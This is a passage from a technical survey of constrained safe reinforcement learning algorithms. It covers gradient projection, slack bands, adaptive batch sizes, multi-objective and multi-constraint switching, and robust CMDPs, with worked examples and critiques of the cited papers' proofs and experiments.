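where a is a number between 0 and 1. The correction comes from the shortest parameter change that would bring a linear approximation of the cost back to the budget. It grows with the violation and calls for shorter steps where cost is steep, to avoid overshooting. The first of Nesterov's two switching schemes sets its constraint steps by the same principle. In the running example, a full correction from x = 1.2 would be a single step of 0.2, as in the last row of the table above.

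Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five runs each. Its average final cost was below the limit on all nine, while PPO with a plain multiplier exceeded the limit on four. CSPO still violated the limit during training. On a running task with a four-legged robot, recovery from a violation took an average of 3.6 epochs where cost changed slowly with the parameters and 5.3 where it changed steeply. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, CSPO earned a reward of 2,008, while another method that also met the limit earned 2,871. The value of a differed between locomotion and navigation tasks, so CSPO, too, has a setting to tune.

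Liu and colleagues designed SGPC to stop a safe policy from drifting back over the budget as its multiplier falls. When the critic predicts a cost above the limit, SGPC samples small changes to the action and trains the policy towards a nearby action with lower predicted cost. A second multiplier, which controls the strength of this guidance, grows while the guidance is active and never falls. After a new violation, the guidance therefore resumes at the strength it had already reached.

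On a walking task, adding SGPC to a standard multiplier method reduced the average cost from 27.1 to 1.5 and its standard deviation from 36.9 to 3.1, while reward tripled. On a car navigation task, cost fell from 25.9 to 13.0, but reward also fell, from 34.8 to 31.8. Because these costs are far below the limit of 25, much of the added stability may come from keeping a large margin rather than from controlling the policy more precisely at the budget. The results show that multipliers oscillate and that corrections help, but they don't show whether a corrected multiplier oscillates less than switching, because neither SGPC nor CSPO was compared with CRPO.

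## Projection and a slack band, 2024: PCRPO

When the cost is near the budget, CRPO can alternate between reward steps and cost steps that partly undo each other. In *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this with steps that improve reward and cost together. Their method, projection constraint-rectified policy optimization (PCRPO), still takes pure reward steps and pure cost steps when the cost is far from the budget. In a slack band around the budget, it removes from each gradient the part that works against the other, then combines the two.

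### Gradient surgery in multi-task learning

The projection comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks together. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two task gradients conflicting when the angle between them is above 90°. A small step that helps one task then harms the other. Their algorithm, PCGrad, subtracts from each conflicting gradient its component along the other:

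g_1⁺ = g_1 − (g_1·g_2 / ‖g_2‖²) g_2

g_2⁺ = g_2 − (g_1·g_2 / ‖g_1‖²) g_1

The new g_1⁺ is perpendicular to the original g_2, so a small step along it leaves task 2 unchanged to first order. PCGrad then combines the two projected gradients. If the original gradients do not conflict, PCGrad does not change them.

Yu and colleagues expect conflict between task gradients to cause trouble when the gradients also differ greatly in length and curvature is high. A step then improves the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and harms the other task more. They do not think conflict is harmful in itself, because the average gradient is still the right direction if the goal is the best average over tasks. On Meta-World, a suite of robot manipulation tasks, soft actor-critic with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in one set and about 70% of the tasks in a set of 50. Separately trained agents eventually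 did as well, but needed about 2 million more samples on the first set and 15 million more on the second.

For two convex tasks and small enough steps, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad reaches either the best sum of the two objectives or a point where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. There, both projections are zero and the algorithm stops. They consider this second outcome unlikely in practice because small-batch gradients are noisy.

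Let g_r be the reward gradient and g_c = −∇J_1 the cost-reducing gradient. (Some papers use the opposite sign for g_c, including *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where conflict means a positive inner product.) At an optimum of a CMDP where the budget binds, g_r is a positive multiple of ∇J_1, so a successful run should arrive at a point where g_r and g_c point in exactly opposite directions. Yu and colleagues could set this case aside for two tasks, but it matters a great deal when the two objectives are reward and cost.

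### The rule

PCRPO adds an upper slack h⁺ ≥ 0 and a lower slack h⁻ ≤ 0 to the budget d. Its update depends on the estimated cost:

- above d + h⁺, it takes a cost step;
- below d + h⁻, it takes a reward step;
- in between, it takes a blended step.

A blended step first checks for conflict, with g_r⁺ and g_c⁺ defined by the projection formulas above:

if g_r·g_c < 0: θ ← θ + α · ½( g_r⁺ + g_c⁺ )

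otherwise: θ ← θ + α · ½( g_r + g_c )

In the running example (maximize −½((x − 3)² + y²) subject to x ≤ 1), the reward gradient at the point (1, 1) is (2, −1) and the cost-reducing gradient is (−1, 0). Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. Projection turns them into (0, −1) and (−0.2, −0.4), and the blend is their average, (−0.1, −0.7). To first order, this raises reward by 0.5 and lowers cost by 0.1 per unit of step size. The plain average of the two original gradients, (0.5, −0.5), would raise cost by 0.5.

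A CRPO reward step at (1, 1) would gain ten times as much reward as the blended step, but cost steps would then have to bring x back. Over 30 steps from this point with a step size of 0.1, we found that blended steps shrink y to about 0.10 of its starting value, compared with 0.35 for hard switching. Blending does better here because every step in the band makes some progress on reward.

### What a blended step achieves

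Let ψ be the angle between g_r and g_c. When the gradients conflict, g_c⁺ is perpendicular to g_r and contributes nothing to the first-order change in reward. The contribution of g_r⁺ is g_r⁺·g_r = sin²ψ ‖g_r‖². The same reasoning applies to cost, so after averaging, per unit of step size,

- reward rises by ½ sin²ψ ‖g_r‖²;
- cost falls by ½ sin²ψ ‖g_c‖².

Neither change can have the wrong sign, but both scale with sin²ψ, which is 0.97 at 100°, 0.5 at 135° and 0.03 at 170°. A blended step therefore barely improves either objective when the gradients are nearly opposed.

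Expanding the projections shows what PCRPO does in terms of multipliers. With k = |cos ψ|, the sum of the projected gradients is

g_r⁺ + g_c⁺ = (1 + k‖g_c‖/‖g_r‖) g_r + (1 + k‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖) g_c.

At (1, 1), the blended step weights the reward gradient by 1.4 and the cost-reducing gradient by 3, so it points in the same direction as a Lagrangian step with a multiplier of 3/1.4 ≈ 2.14. A multiplier of 2 would leave the cost unchanged to first order at this point, so the slightly larger multiplier reduces it.

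PCRPO in effect computes a new multiplier at every step from the two gradients alone. This avoids the lag of an ordinary multiplier but leaves the budget out of the calculation. The same two gradients produce the same blend whether the policy is at the top or bottom of the band, so nothing in a blended step steers the cost towards the budget.

### Stopping inside the band

At y = 0 in the example, the reward gradient is (3 − x, 0), which points in exactly the opposite direction to (−1, 0) for every x below 3. The blend is zero at these points, so a run that reaches one of them inside the band stays there.

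Suppose the slacks are ±0.5, so that blended steps apply for x between 0.5 and 1.5. We followed two runs with a step size of 0.1. The first starts at (0, 1), enters the band after two reward steps and settles at x ≈ 0.53, where its reward is about −3.05, compared with −2 at the constrained optimum. The second starts at (1.4, 1) and settles at x ≈ 1.29, which violates the constraint by 0.29. Neither run moves again. Upadhyay and colleagues' soft switching avoids this problem in the same example because its weights depend on the cost, so the weighted gradients balance at only one point in the band.

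The behaviour has a close parallel in multi-task learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, point out that PCGrad can converge to any point in the Pareto set, the points from which no move improves one objective without harming another. On a two-parameter test problem, ordinary gradient descent got stuck from two of five starting points. PCGrad reached the Pareto set from all five, but the point it reached depended on where it started. Any point in the set may be acceptable in multi-task learning, but a CMDP with a binding budget requires the one where the cost equals the budget.

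Noise prevents the two gradients from being exactly opposed, as Yu and colleagues say, but it doesn't necessarily move the policy towards the budget. If only the y component of the reward gradient is slightly noisy, the blend in our example lowers x on average, so the run drifts to the bottom of the band. In a large network, heavy, independent noise in both gradients makes the two estimates almost perpendicular, so the projection removes very little and the blend is close to the plain average. At y = 0 the plain average is ½(2 − x, 0), which pushes x up to the top of the band.

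The plain average amounts to a fixed multiplier of 1. In the example, the correct multiplier is 2, so the average gives cost too little weight and the policy goes over budget. If the correct multiplier were below 1, the same noise would push the policy under budget. A noisy run's typical cost therefore depends on the amount of noise and the units of reward and cost, as well as the slacks the user chose.

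With a narrow band, a policy that stalls can be only slightly off budget. But if the band is too narrow, the alternation returns, as it does with soft switching. Gu and colleagues sensibly address this trade-off with a schedule that shrinks the slack during training.

### Checks on the theory

The PCRPO paper supports its method with claims about the length of the update and a theorem about improvement. The findings below are from our own checks of these claims, the theorem, and the algorithm's stated limits.

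Gu and colleagues say that when the reward and cost gradients conflict, averaging the projected gradients gives a longer update than averaging the original ones. This is true for gradients of equal length, because the projected average then points in the same direction as the plain average and is 1 + k times as long, where k is the negative of the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The claim can fail when the lengths differ. For g_r = (10, 0) and g_c = (−0.707, 0.707), the projected average is (2.5, 2.85), which has length about 3.8, while the plain average is (4.65, 0.35), which has length about 4.7.

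The exact condition involves a quantity that Yu and colleagues call gradient magnitude similarity,

Φ = 2‖g_r‖‖g_c‖ / (‖g_r‖² + ‖g_c‖²),

which is 1 for equal lengths and near 0 for very unequal ones. The projected average is longer when Φ(2 − k²) > k. At an angle of 135°, this fails once one gradient is about four times as long as the other. Reward and cost have unrelated units, so such a difference is nothing unusual. At (1, 1) in the running example the two averages have the same length, 0.707, and the whole benefit of projection comes from the change of direction.

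The failure does little harm to the algorithm, because an optimizer that scales each update to a KL limit discards the update's original length. But the failure weakens the explanation of why projection should help. With such an optimizer, projection changes nothing when the two gradients have equal length. Any gain must come from cases where one gradient is longer and projection raises the relative weight of the shorter one.

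Near a stall, scaling to a KL limit also turns a blended gradient of length 0.001 into a full-sized step. With noisy estimates, the direction of that step may be mostly noise, in which case the policy wanders instead of stopping.

The monotonic improvement theorem is about the sum of the two objectives, J_0 − J_1, not the best policy within budget. In the running example, the sum is largest at x = 2, which is 1 over budget. Measuring cost in units half as large would double every cost and move the maximum to x = 1, which happens to match the budget. Since the choice of units is arbitrary, a guarantee about the sum doesn't show how close PCRPO comes to solving the CMDP. The guarantee also holds if the policy stalls anywhere in the band, because the sum does not fall while the policy stays the same. CRPO's Theorem 1 is much stronger in this respect.

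The paper's prose and pseudocode differ on two limiting cases of the slack values, and only the pseudocode matches the definitions. Under those definitions, setting both slacks to zero removes the band and reduces PCRPO to CRPO with zero tolerance. If the band has no limit on either side, every step is a blended step, so the budget does not affect training.

The printed schedule shrinks the slack by a fraction 1/T of its current value at each step, so about 37% (1/e) of the initial slack remains after T steps. A slack of 300 would end at about 110. Removing 1/T of the initial slack at each step would bring it to zero. Under the printed schedule, the final policy can still stall well away from the budget.

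### Experiments

Gu and colleagues compared PCRPO with CRPO on Safety-MuJoCo, a benchmark of simulated robots they developed for the paper. On velocity tasks from OmniSafe, where a robot earns reward for moving and incurs cost for moving too fast, they compared it with PCPO, CUP and PPO with a multiplier. PCPO and CUP also use projection, but they move the policy back towards the constraint set after each update, whereas PCRPO projects gradients before the update. Gu and colleagues report that PCRPO balanced reward and safety better than these baselines.

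The slack they allowed differs a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Cost limit | Slack | Blended steps between | Slack as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 40 | ±5 | 35 and 45 | 12.5% |
| HumanoidStandup | 1,200 | ±300 | 900 and 1,500 | 25% |
| Ant | 0.5 | ±0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 50% |

On Ant, a policy's cost can exceed the limit by 50% without triggering any cost steps. A higher reward than CRPO's is therefore meaningful only if PCRPO's final cost is compared with the limit, not the top of the band. The band's relative width also affects how strongly the two methods reduce cost. PCRPO is fairly close to a switching method with a slack of 12.5%, but spends much more of a run on blended steps with a slack of 50%.

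On some tasks, PCRPO began optimizing for safety only after 640,000 environment steps. This delay can be reasonable in simulation, since a cost limit is of little use to a robot that cannot yet walk, but until it ends PCRPO only maximizes reward. These runs therefore cannot support the claim that every policy during training is near budget. They are a fair test of the final policies only if CRPO had the same delay.

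Two ablations are meant to isolate parts of the method, one by varying the slack and the other by removing gradient surgery. The slack comparison is hard to interpret because *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists different KL limits for different slack variants. The KL limit bounds step length, which affects both overshoot and learning speed, so a difference between variants could come from the slack or the KL limit.

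The surgery ablation tests whether projection adds anything to a plain average inside the band, which is the more interesting question. The result would be easier to interpret with a record of how often the gradients conflicted and how unequal their lengths were, because projection makes no difference without conflict and only a small one when the lengths are similar. The paper's text does not state the number of random seeds, which makes it difficult to judge whether moderate differences would recur, given the spread between runs that Spoor and colleagues found.

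The reported advantage is still plausible, because a method that keeps improving reward near the budget should outperform one that alternates, at least when the gradients are not close to opposed. The experiments don't show whether the gain comes from projection, from blending in general, or from a band that tolerates extra cost. Testing CRPO with its tolerance raised to h⁺ would help check the last explanation, and plotting where the cost settles from different starting policies would show whether stalling happens in real networks.

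*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a later benchmark, trained PCRPO and CRPO on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, with random noise in either the robot's actions or the cost that the agent observes. The noise was normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3. CRPO's performance fell quickly, while PCRPO held up better and even did better with noise than without it.

The band may explain the result for disturbed costs. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the noise is independent between steps, a standard deviation of 0.3 per step adds an error of about 9.5 to the total cost of an episode, or 2.4 to an average over 16 episodes. That is enough to reverse CRPO's test for a policy near its single threshold, but it would rarely move the estimate across a band 10 wide, like the one Gu and colleagues used for Walker. This explanation does not apply to disturbed actions.

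PCRPO's improvement under disturbance is harder to explain. *Robust Gymnasium* suggests that suitable disturbances during training may improve performance. They could free a policy that has stalled in the band, but ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern, and results from one robot are not enough to decide between these explanations.

### How often the gradients conflict

PCRPO's projection matters only if reward and cost often conflict. There are few measurements of how often this happens, but *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) found conflict less than 10% of the time in safe navigation.

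The figure does not apply directly to PCRPO. Li and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the robot's action in a given state, not the policy's parameters. They also count a conflict only when the combined direction would worsen one of the two objectives. Two gradients can be more than 90° apart without this happening, so angles above 90° may be more common than the figure suggests. Still, it makes sense that navigation produces less conflict than velocity tasks. A robot can often go around a hazard with little loss of reward, but a speed limit restricts the speed that earns reward.

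Li and colleagues' algorithm, COX-Q, avoids the stall by training its policy with a multiplier and projecting only when it chooses exploratory actions. In states where the predicted cost is over the limit, it replaces the Lagrangian direction with the nearest one that worsens neither reward nor cost. This direction also shrinks to zero near an optimum, and Li and colleagues had to add an adaptive limit on exploration because the remaining direction kept changing sign. But when the direction vanishes, the agent only explores less, and the multiplier still determines where the policy settles.

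### Later versions of the blend

Other methods kept PCRPO's blend unchanged. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) uses the same three kinds of step but changes how much data the agent collects for them. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the symmetric projection to a different problem, in which the agent must reach a target and avoid danger with a required probability, at the lowest cost. Before computing any gradients, it sorts the sampled states by whether they meet the reach-avoid requirement. States that do not yet meet it contribute only to the reach-avoid objective, and the rest contribute to both objectives, with projection if the two gradients conflict. The constraint therefore determines how each state contributes, whereas PCRPO makes one decision for the whole batch.

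Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, object that PCRPO's blend has fixed proportions throughout the band and so ignores how close the policy is to a violation. They also dislike having to set the slack by hand. Their method gives the cost gradient a weight that rises smoothly with the average episode cost c,

w_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(c − mC))), w_r = 1 − w_c,

where C is the cost limit, m is a fraction below 1 that places the midpoint under the limit, and κ sets how sharply the weight changes. This removes the band, although m and κ are settings to tune in place of the slacks.

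The criticism of fixed proportions is right, and it identifies the cause of the stall. KFCPO's remedy has a flaw of its own, because under conflict it projects only the cost-reducing gradient:

update direction = w_r g_r + w_c g_c⁺.

The reward gradient keeps the component that raises cost. At (1, 1) in the running example, the direction is w_r(2, −1) + w_c(−0.2, −0.4), which lowers cost only if w_c is more than ten times w_r, meaning w_c is above about 0.91. When the gradients are exactly opposed, g_c⁺ is zero and only w_r g_r remains, so the policy moves towards higher cost even if it is already over the limit. A small w_r slows this movement, but KFCPO also scales its updates towards a KL limit, up to a maximum factor, which can undo part of the slowdown.

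Lim and Yoo acknowledge that an update can retain a component that raises cost, and they describe this as a limitation of gradient surgery. With two gradients, only the one-sided version has this limitation. When both gradients are projected, as in PCGrad and PCRPO, a blended step never raises cost to first order. Lim and Yoo argue that the remaining component is harmless because it is large only when the policy is well within the limit. Their argument holds when the gradients conflict moderately, where a w_c near 1 outweighs the component, but not when the gradients are almost exactly opposed.

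Lim and Yoo report that, despite this worst case, KFCPO's average return on Safety-Gymnasium tasks was 10.3% to 50.2% higher than that of the best baseline that respected the cost limit. Noise in the gradient estimates probably keeps the projected cost gradient from vanishing. KFCPO also approximates the Fisher matrix differently and cancels any minibatch update that moves the policy too far, so these figures do not show how much the cost-dependent weights contribute.

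## Sample size and several objectives, 2024–2025

PCRPO and KFCPO change the update direction when the cost is near the budget. Shangding Gu, PCRPO's first author, also led two projects that change other parts of the switching rule. One adjusts how much data the agent collects for each update, and the other replaces the single reward with several.

### Batch size set by the gradient angle

*Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* calls its algorithm efficient safe policy optimization (ESPO). It keeps PCRPO's three kinds of step but lets the reward and cost gradients in a blended step have unequal weights x_r and x_c, which sum to 1. The new part is a rule for the next batch, starting from a default size of X environment steps:

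- after a blended step with gradient conflict, collect X(1 + ζ⁺) steps;
- after any other update, collect X(1 + ζ⁻) steps.

Here ζ⁺ is zero or positive and ζ⁻ is negative. The argument is that a compromise between conflicting gradients needs accurate estimates of both, while rougher estimates are enough when the gradients agree or only one is used.

On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, the settings were X = 20,000, ζ⁺ = 0.1 and ζ⁻ = −0.4. The cost limit was 25 with a slack of 9 on either side, so blended steps applied between 16 and 34. Four updates might go like this:

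| Estimated cost | Angle between gradients | Update | Next batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | not used | reward step | 12,000 |
| 22 | 120° | blended, with projection | 22,000 |
| 27 | 80° | blended, no projection | 12,000 |
| 36 | not used | cost step | 12,000 |

The four batches total 58,000 steps, compared with 80,000 at the default size. The extra data arrives one update late because the angle comes from the batch the agent has already collected.

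ESPO's small batch after a cost step is questionable. ESPO also uses this batch to estimate the cost for the next switching test, and making the batch 40% smaller raises the standard error by about 29%. ESPO therefore tests the constraint less accurately just after finding a serious violation.

### Where the savings come from

The experiments compared ESPO with CRPO and PCRPO on three Safety-MuJoCo tasks, and with PCPO, CUP and PPO with a multiplier on two OmniSafe tasks. Every method ran for 500 updates, with at least three random seeds. We calculated the last column below from the reported totals, assuming the two batch sizes stayed fixed during training.

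| Task | Small and large batch | Samples, ESPO and baselines | Saving | Implied share of updates with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 11,200 and 17,600 | 5.7 and 8 million | 29% | 3% |
| Walker | 8,000 and 16,000 | 6.2 and 8 million | 23% | 55% |
| HumanoidStandup | 8,000 and 16,000 | 5.1 and 8 million | 36% | 28% |
| Hopper | 12,000 and 22,000 | 7.3 and 10 million | 27% | 26% |
| Ant | 12,000 and 22,000 | 7.6 and 10 million | 24% | 32% |

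The abstract claims savings of 25–29%, which matches the averages for the two benchmarks rather than the range across tasks.

On Reacher, conflict was so rare that ESPO behaved almost like PCRPO with a fixed batch of 11,200 steps. On Walker and HumanoidStandup, ζ⁺ was zero, so ESPO never collected more than the default. The savings are also measured in data per update, not in the data needed to reach a given reward. The ESPO paper reports higher rewards than CRPO and PCRPO on Reacher and Walker, and about the same reward as PCRPO on HumanoidStandup. These results are encouraging, but they may only mean that 16,000 steps per update was more than these tasks needed. Running PCRPO with a smaller fixed batch would test this.

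One ESPO ablation varies the batch size used when the reward and cost gradients conflict. On Walker, raising it from 16,000 to 19,200 increased the reward but lengthened training from 58 to 67 minutes, compared with 71 minutes for CRPO. On HumanoidStandup, ESPO took 76.5% of CRPO's training time and 74% of PCRPO's. ESPO's abstract reports an overall time saving of 21–38%.

The slack settings complicate the comparison with CRPO. On HumanoidStandup, the cost limit was 1,400, and ESPO took blended steps when the cost was between 1,400 and 1,700. It took 298 reward steps, 199 blended steps and 3 pure cost steps, while CRPO took 178 reward steps and 322 cost steps. The paper presents this as evidence of less oscillation, but delaying pure cost steps until the policy is 21% over the limit would alone produce much of the difference. On Walker, the blending range had no upper bound, so ESPO never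 took a pure cost step. On Reacher, the range had no lower bound, so ESPO never took a pure reward step after safety optimization began.

### What the ESPO proofs cover

ESPO has the same proven 1/√T convergence rate as CRPO for softmax policies in problems with finitely many states and actions. As with CRPO, the output is drawn at random from the policies produced during training. Each policy's probability is proportional to the weight given to reward in its update. According to the paper, the result also covers PCRPO, which previously had no such guarantee.

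The proof sets the lower slack to zero, so blended steps happen only at or above the budget, which is why the theorem can hold even though blended steps can stall. In the running example, where the optimum is at x = 1, a run that stalls in a band from 1 to 1 + h⁺ earns at least as much as the constrained optimum and violates the budget by at most h⁺. The theorem does not cover the symmetric bands used for Hopper and Ant, where a policy can also stall below the budget.

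One step in the proof, as printed, also wrongly assumes that the effective weights on the two gradients, after projection, sum to at most 2. At the point (1, 1) in the running example, the weights are 0.7 and 1.5, which sum to 2.2, and the sum can grow without limit as the gradient lengths become more unequal.

A second result is that once ESPO's cost falls below the top of the band, it stays there, assuming exact cost values, small steps and suitable weights. The proof sets x_c = 1, which turns the blended step used when the gradients don't conflict into a plain cost step. The convergence proof requires x_r to be at least ½, so the two results do not apply to the same settings.

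The claim about sample efficiency rests on a stronger assumption, that critic error falls linearly with batch size. Projection can increase the effect of critic errors when gradients conflict. If an error has 1.5 times the effect in a conflicted update, adding 2,000 samples there makes up for removing 3,000 from other updates, which saves 1,000. This reasoning is sensible for small adjustments, but sampling error usually falls with the square root of the batch size, so each added sample makes up for fewer removed ones as the batches become more unequal. The proof shows that some reallocation saves samples, but it does not show that the chosen values of ζ⁺ and ζ⁻ do.

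### Several reward objectives

A walking robot might have one reward for moving and another for keeping its body high. In *Safe and Balanced*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2025) keep such objectives separate and look for a policy that is Pareto-optimal among those within the cost limits. Their algorithm, constraint-rectified multi-objective policy optimization (CR-MOPO), changes only CRPO's reward step, so that it combines the gradients of all the reward objectives.

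Let g_i be the gradient of objective i multiplied by the user's preference ξ_i for that objective, and let v be the sum of all the g_i. CR-MOPO chooses the direction d that maximizes

min_i (g_i·d) − (ψ₁/2) dᵀFd − (ψ₂/2)‖d − v‖².

The first term is the gain for the objective that improves least. The second uses the Fisher matrix F to limit the change in the policy, and the third keeps d close to the plain sum v.

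To solve this, Gu and colleagues use the fact that the smallest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average. They replace the minimum with an average whose weights θ_i are nonnegative and sum to 1. For any fixed θ, the best d has a closed form, so the search is over one number per objective instead of one per network parameter. The solution is

d = (ψ₁F + ψ₂I)⁻¹ Σ (θ_i + ψ₂) g_i.

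With g_1 = (3, 0), g_2 = (−1, 1) and F equal to the identity matrix, the plain sum (2, 1) raises the first objective by 6 per unit of step size but lowers the second by 1. With ψ₂ = 0.5, the best θ is about (0.09, 0.91), which gives the gradients weights of 0.59 and 1.41. Apart from a common scale factor, the combined step is (0.35, 1.41), which raises both objectives by 1.06. If ψ₂ is above 2, the third term brings the step so close to the plain sum that the step again lowers the second objective.

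### Weights that depend on noisy gradients

In practice, the algorithm computes the weights from noisy gradient estimates and then applies the weights to those same estimates, so the combined step can be biased even when each estimate is correct on average.

Suppose two objectives both have a true gradient of 1 along a single parameter. The estimate for the first is always 1, while the estimate for the second is 0 or 2 with equal probability. If we ignore the ψ₂ term, the rule gives all the weight to the objective that would gain least, which is the one with the smaller estimate. The step is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it averages 0.5 instead of the 1 that the true gradients would give. With more parameters, the same effect can change the direction of the step as well as its length.

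One remedy is to estimate the gradients accurately enough that the noise becomes negligible. The other is to average the weights over time:

λ̂_τ = μ λ̂_{τ−1} + (1 − μ) λ_τ,

where λ_τ holds the newly computed weights and τ counts the combined steps. Earlier weights do not depend on the noise in the current batch. With μ = 0.9 and earlier weights averaging one half each, the average step in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The price is a lag, since the weights now respond slowly when the conflict between objectives changes.

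The convergence theorem covers both remedies. With noisy but unbiased value estimates, it requires 1 − μ to be at most (1 − γ)/(mτ√(|S||A|)) for m objectives. For two objectives, 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.005/τ. By our calculation, the initial weights would still make up about 93% of the average after a million combined steps. In this case, the theorem effectively covers a nearly fixed weighting of the objectives rather than weights that adapt to conflict.

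### What the theorem says about balance

For finitely many states and actions, Gu and colleagues prove that the policy drawn from N0 exceeds each budget by at most a tolerance of order

m(1 + ψ₂)√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)²√T).

The bound on the reward gap is this tolerance divided by ψ₂, so the bound is pessimistic when ψ₂ is small. If the preferences are equal and sum to 1, the weights always sum to ψ₂ + 1/m, and the divisor could be that sum instead.

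The definition of the reward gap matters more than its rate. The theorem bounds the smallest weighted average of the differences between the best policy's objective values and the output policy's, which equals the smallest single difference. If the best policy scores 600 and 400 on two objectives, an output policy that scores 600 and 0 has a gap of zero. Running CRPO on the first objective alone would satisfy the same kind of guarantee. The theorem supports the claim about safety, but evidence that CR-MOPO balances objectives has to come from experiments.

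Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025) propose another way to combine gradients under constraints in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also to stop conflicts from trapping the policy in a local optimum. *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* makes the worst-off objective the target of the whole optimization, for fairness. CR-MOPO, by contrast, applies a max-min rule only to the gains from each step, so a large initial difference between objectives can persist if their gains are equal.

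### Experiments with several objectives

The main multi-objective baseline was LP3, which learns preferences between objectives alongside the policy and handles constraints with adaptive weights. In a walking task with a cost limit of 1.5, CR-MOPO scored above 600 for movement and above 800 for height, while LP3 scored about 250 and 800. In a humanoid task with the same limit, CR-MOPO scored about 600 for moving left and at least 400 for moving forward, while LP3 scored about 400 and 300. CR-MOPO beat or roughly matched LP3 on every objective in these two tasks, which is better evidence of balance than a higher total score would be.

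To compare CR-MOPO with CRPO on HalfCheetah, Gu and colleagues summed the rewards into a single objective for CRPO and set a cost limit of 0.005 per step. CR-MOPO did better on both reward and safety. A variant called CR-MOPO-S did better still. It treated low cost as an additional objective, so it continued to reduce cost when the policy was within the limit, much like PCRPO with no lower bound on its band. Gu and colleagues explain the gain by comparing it to running near the middle of a road instead of along its edge. Comparing CR-MOPO-S with CRPO under a stricter limit would show how much the extra objective contributes, because CRPO would then also stay further from the original limit.

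They also report higher reward and better safety than PCPO and P3O on two OmniSafe velocity tasks. In their own benchmark, as in some of the PCRPO runs, safety optimization began only after an initial period, usually 40 epochs.

### Choosing among violated constraints

When several costs exceed their thresholds, CR-MOPO, like CRPO, may lower any one of them. CRPO's proof holds whichever cost it lowers, but in practice the choice can matter a great deal when the costs conflict.

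Suppose two costs exceed their limits, their gradients have equal length, and the directions that lower them are 150° apart. A step of length 1 along the first direction lowers the first cost by 1, in units of the gradient length, but raises the second by 0.87. Two steps, one along each direction, therefore lower each cost by only 0.13. A single step of length 1 halfway between the two directions would lower each by 0.26, almost four times as much per step.

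Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish conflicting constraints from redundant ones, whose gradients point in nearly the same direction. For a self-driving car, staying in its lane and avoiding collisions may be redundant constraints in some situations, while a minimum speed conflicts with them. Yao and colleagues argue that if most constraints are redundant with one another, random selection will neglect the rest.

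This objection is weaker for the original CRPO, which chooses only among violated constraints. Ten near-copies of one cost may get most of the early cost steps, but once they are satisfied, every remaining cost step goes to the constraint that is still violated. The delay is dangerous if the neglected cost is the most serious one. Yao and colleagues tested a version they had adapted to use multipliers, which always includes the reward gradient and picks one constraint at random from all of them, including those already satisfied.

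Gradient shaping (GradS) goes through the constraints in random order to build a list. It adds a constraint only if the cosine between that constraint's gradient and each gradient already on the list falls between two thresholds, which excludes redundant and conflicting constraints. It then picks one constraint from the list at random and multiplies its gradient by the fraction of all constraints that are on the list.

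The table shows results for PPO with multipliers, using five seeds, on a simulated car driving in a circle. The first task penalizes crossing a boundary and driving too fast, and the second also penalizes driving too slowly. The reported cost is the most violated cost divided by its limit, so values above 1 are violations.

| Constraint gradient used | Two kinds of cost: reward, cost | Three kinds of cost: reward, cost |
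|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 137, 0.61 | 18, 3.13 |
| One at random | 233, 1.85 | 211, 1.85 |
| Most violated | 166, 0.81 | −7, 5.99 |
| GradS | 221, 1.04 | 199, 0.62 |

Using every constraint made the policy too cautious in the first task and left it with little reward in the second. Always choosing the most violated constraint, the most obvious replacement for CRPO's free choice, worked with two kinds of cost but failed badly with three. Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to too little random exploration. GradS was not always better than random selection. With two kinds of cost on a task where a car drives to a goal, random selection had slightly higher reward (31.35 against 30.57) and slightly lower cost (1.03 against 1.11).

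The reason for GradS's advantage is also unclear. With two constraints, the rule as printed matches random selection, except that it halves the gradient when the two constraints are redundant or conflicting. A smaller cost gradient would not normally make a policy safer, so the advantage may come from how the multipliers changed or from other implementation details.

The convergence bound does not settle the question because it includes a term equal to G² times the average number of excluded constraints, where G is the maximum length of a constraint gradient. Ignoring multipliers, the squared gradient it bounds never exceeds G², so the bound is uninformative once GradS excludes an average of one constraint per update.

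AlphaGalileo's *Multi-Constraint Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Environments* describes another approach, FPMCO, which splits the problem into smaller ones and uses projections based on KL divergence to satisfy each set of constraints, instead of selecting a single constraint.

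## Switching when the model is wrong, 2025

The methods so far assume that a policy will run in the environment it trained in. A robot trained in simulation encounters different friction, mass and motor response in the real world, so a policy that stays just within its cost budget in the simulator can exceed it on hardware. In 2025 researchers adapted switching to this problem in two ways. One method evaluates reward and cost under the worst model in a set, and the other adds a safety margin to the cost wherever simulators' predictions differ.

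### The robust constrained problem

A transition model P gives the probability of each next state after each action. A robust CMDP replaces the single model with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible models:

maximize min_P J_0(π, P) subject to max_P J_i(π, P) ≤ d_i for every cost i,

where the minimum and maximum are over the models in 𝒫. The worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for cost. If a delivery robot's floor may be sticky or slippery, the sticky floor slows it down and the slippery one causes collisions. The robust problem scores its reward on the sticky floor and its cost on the slippery one, although no floor is both.

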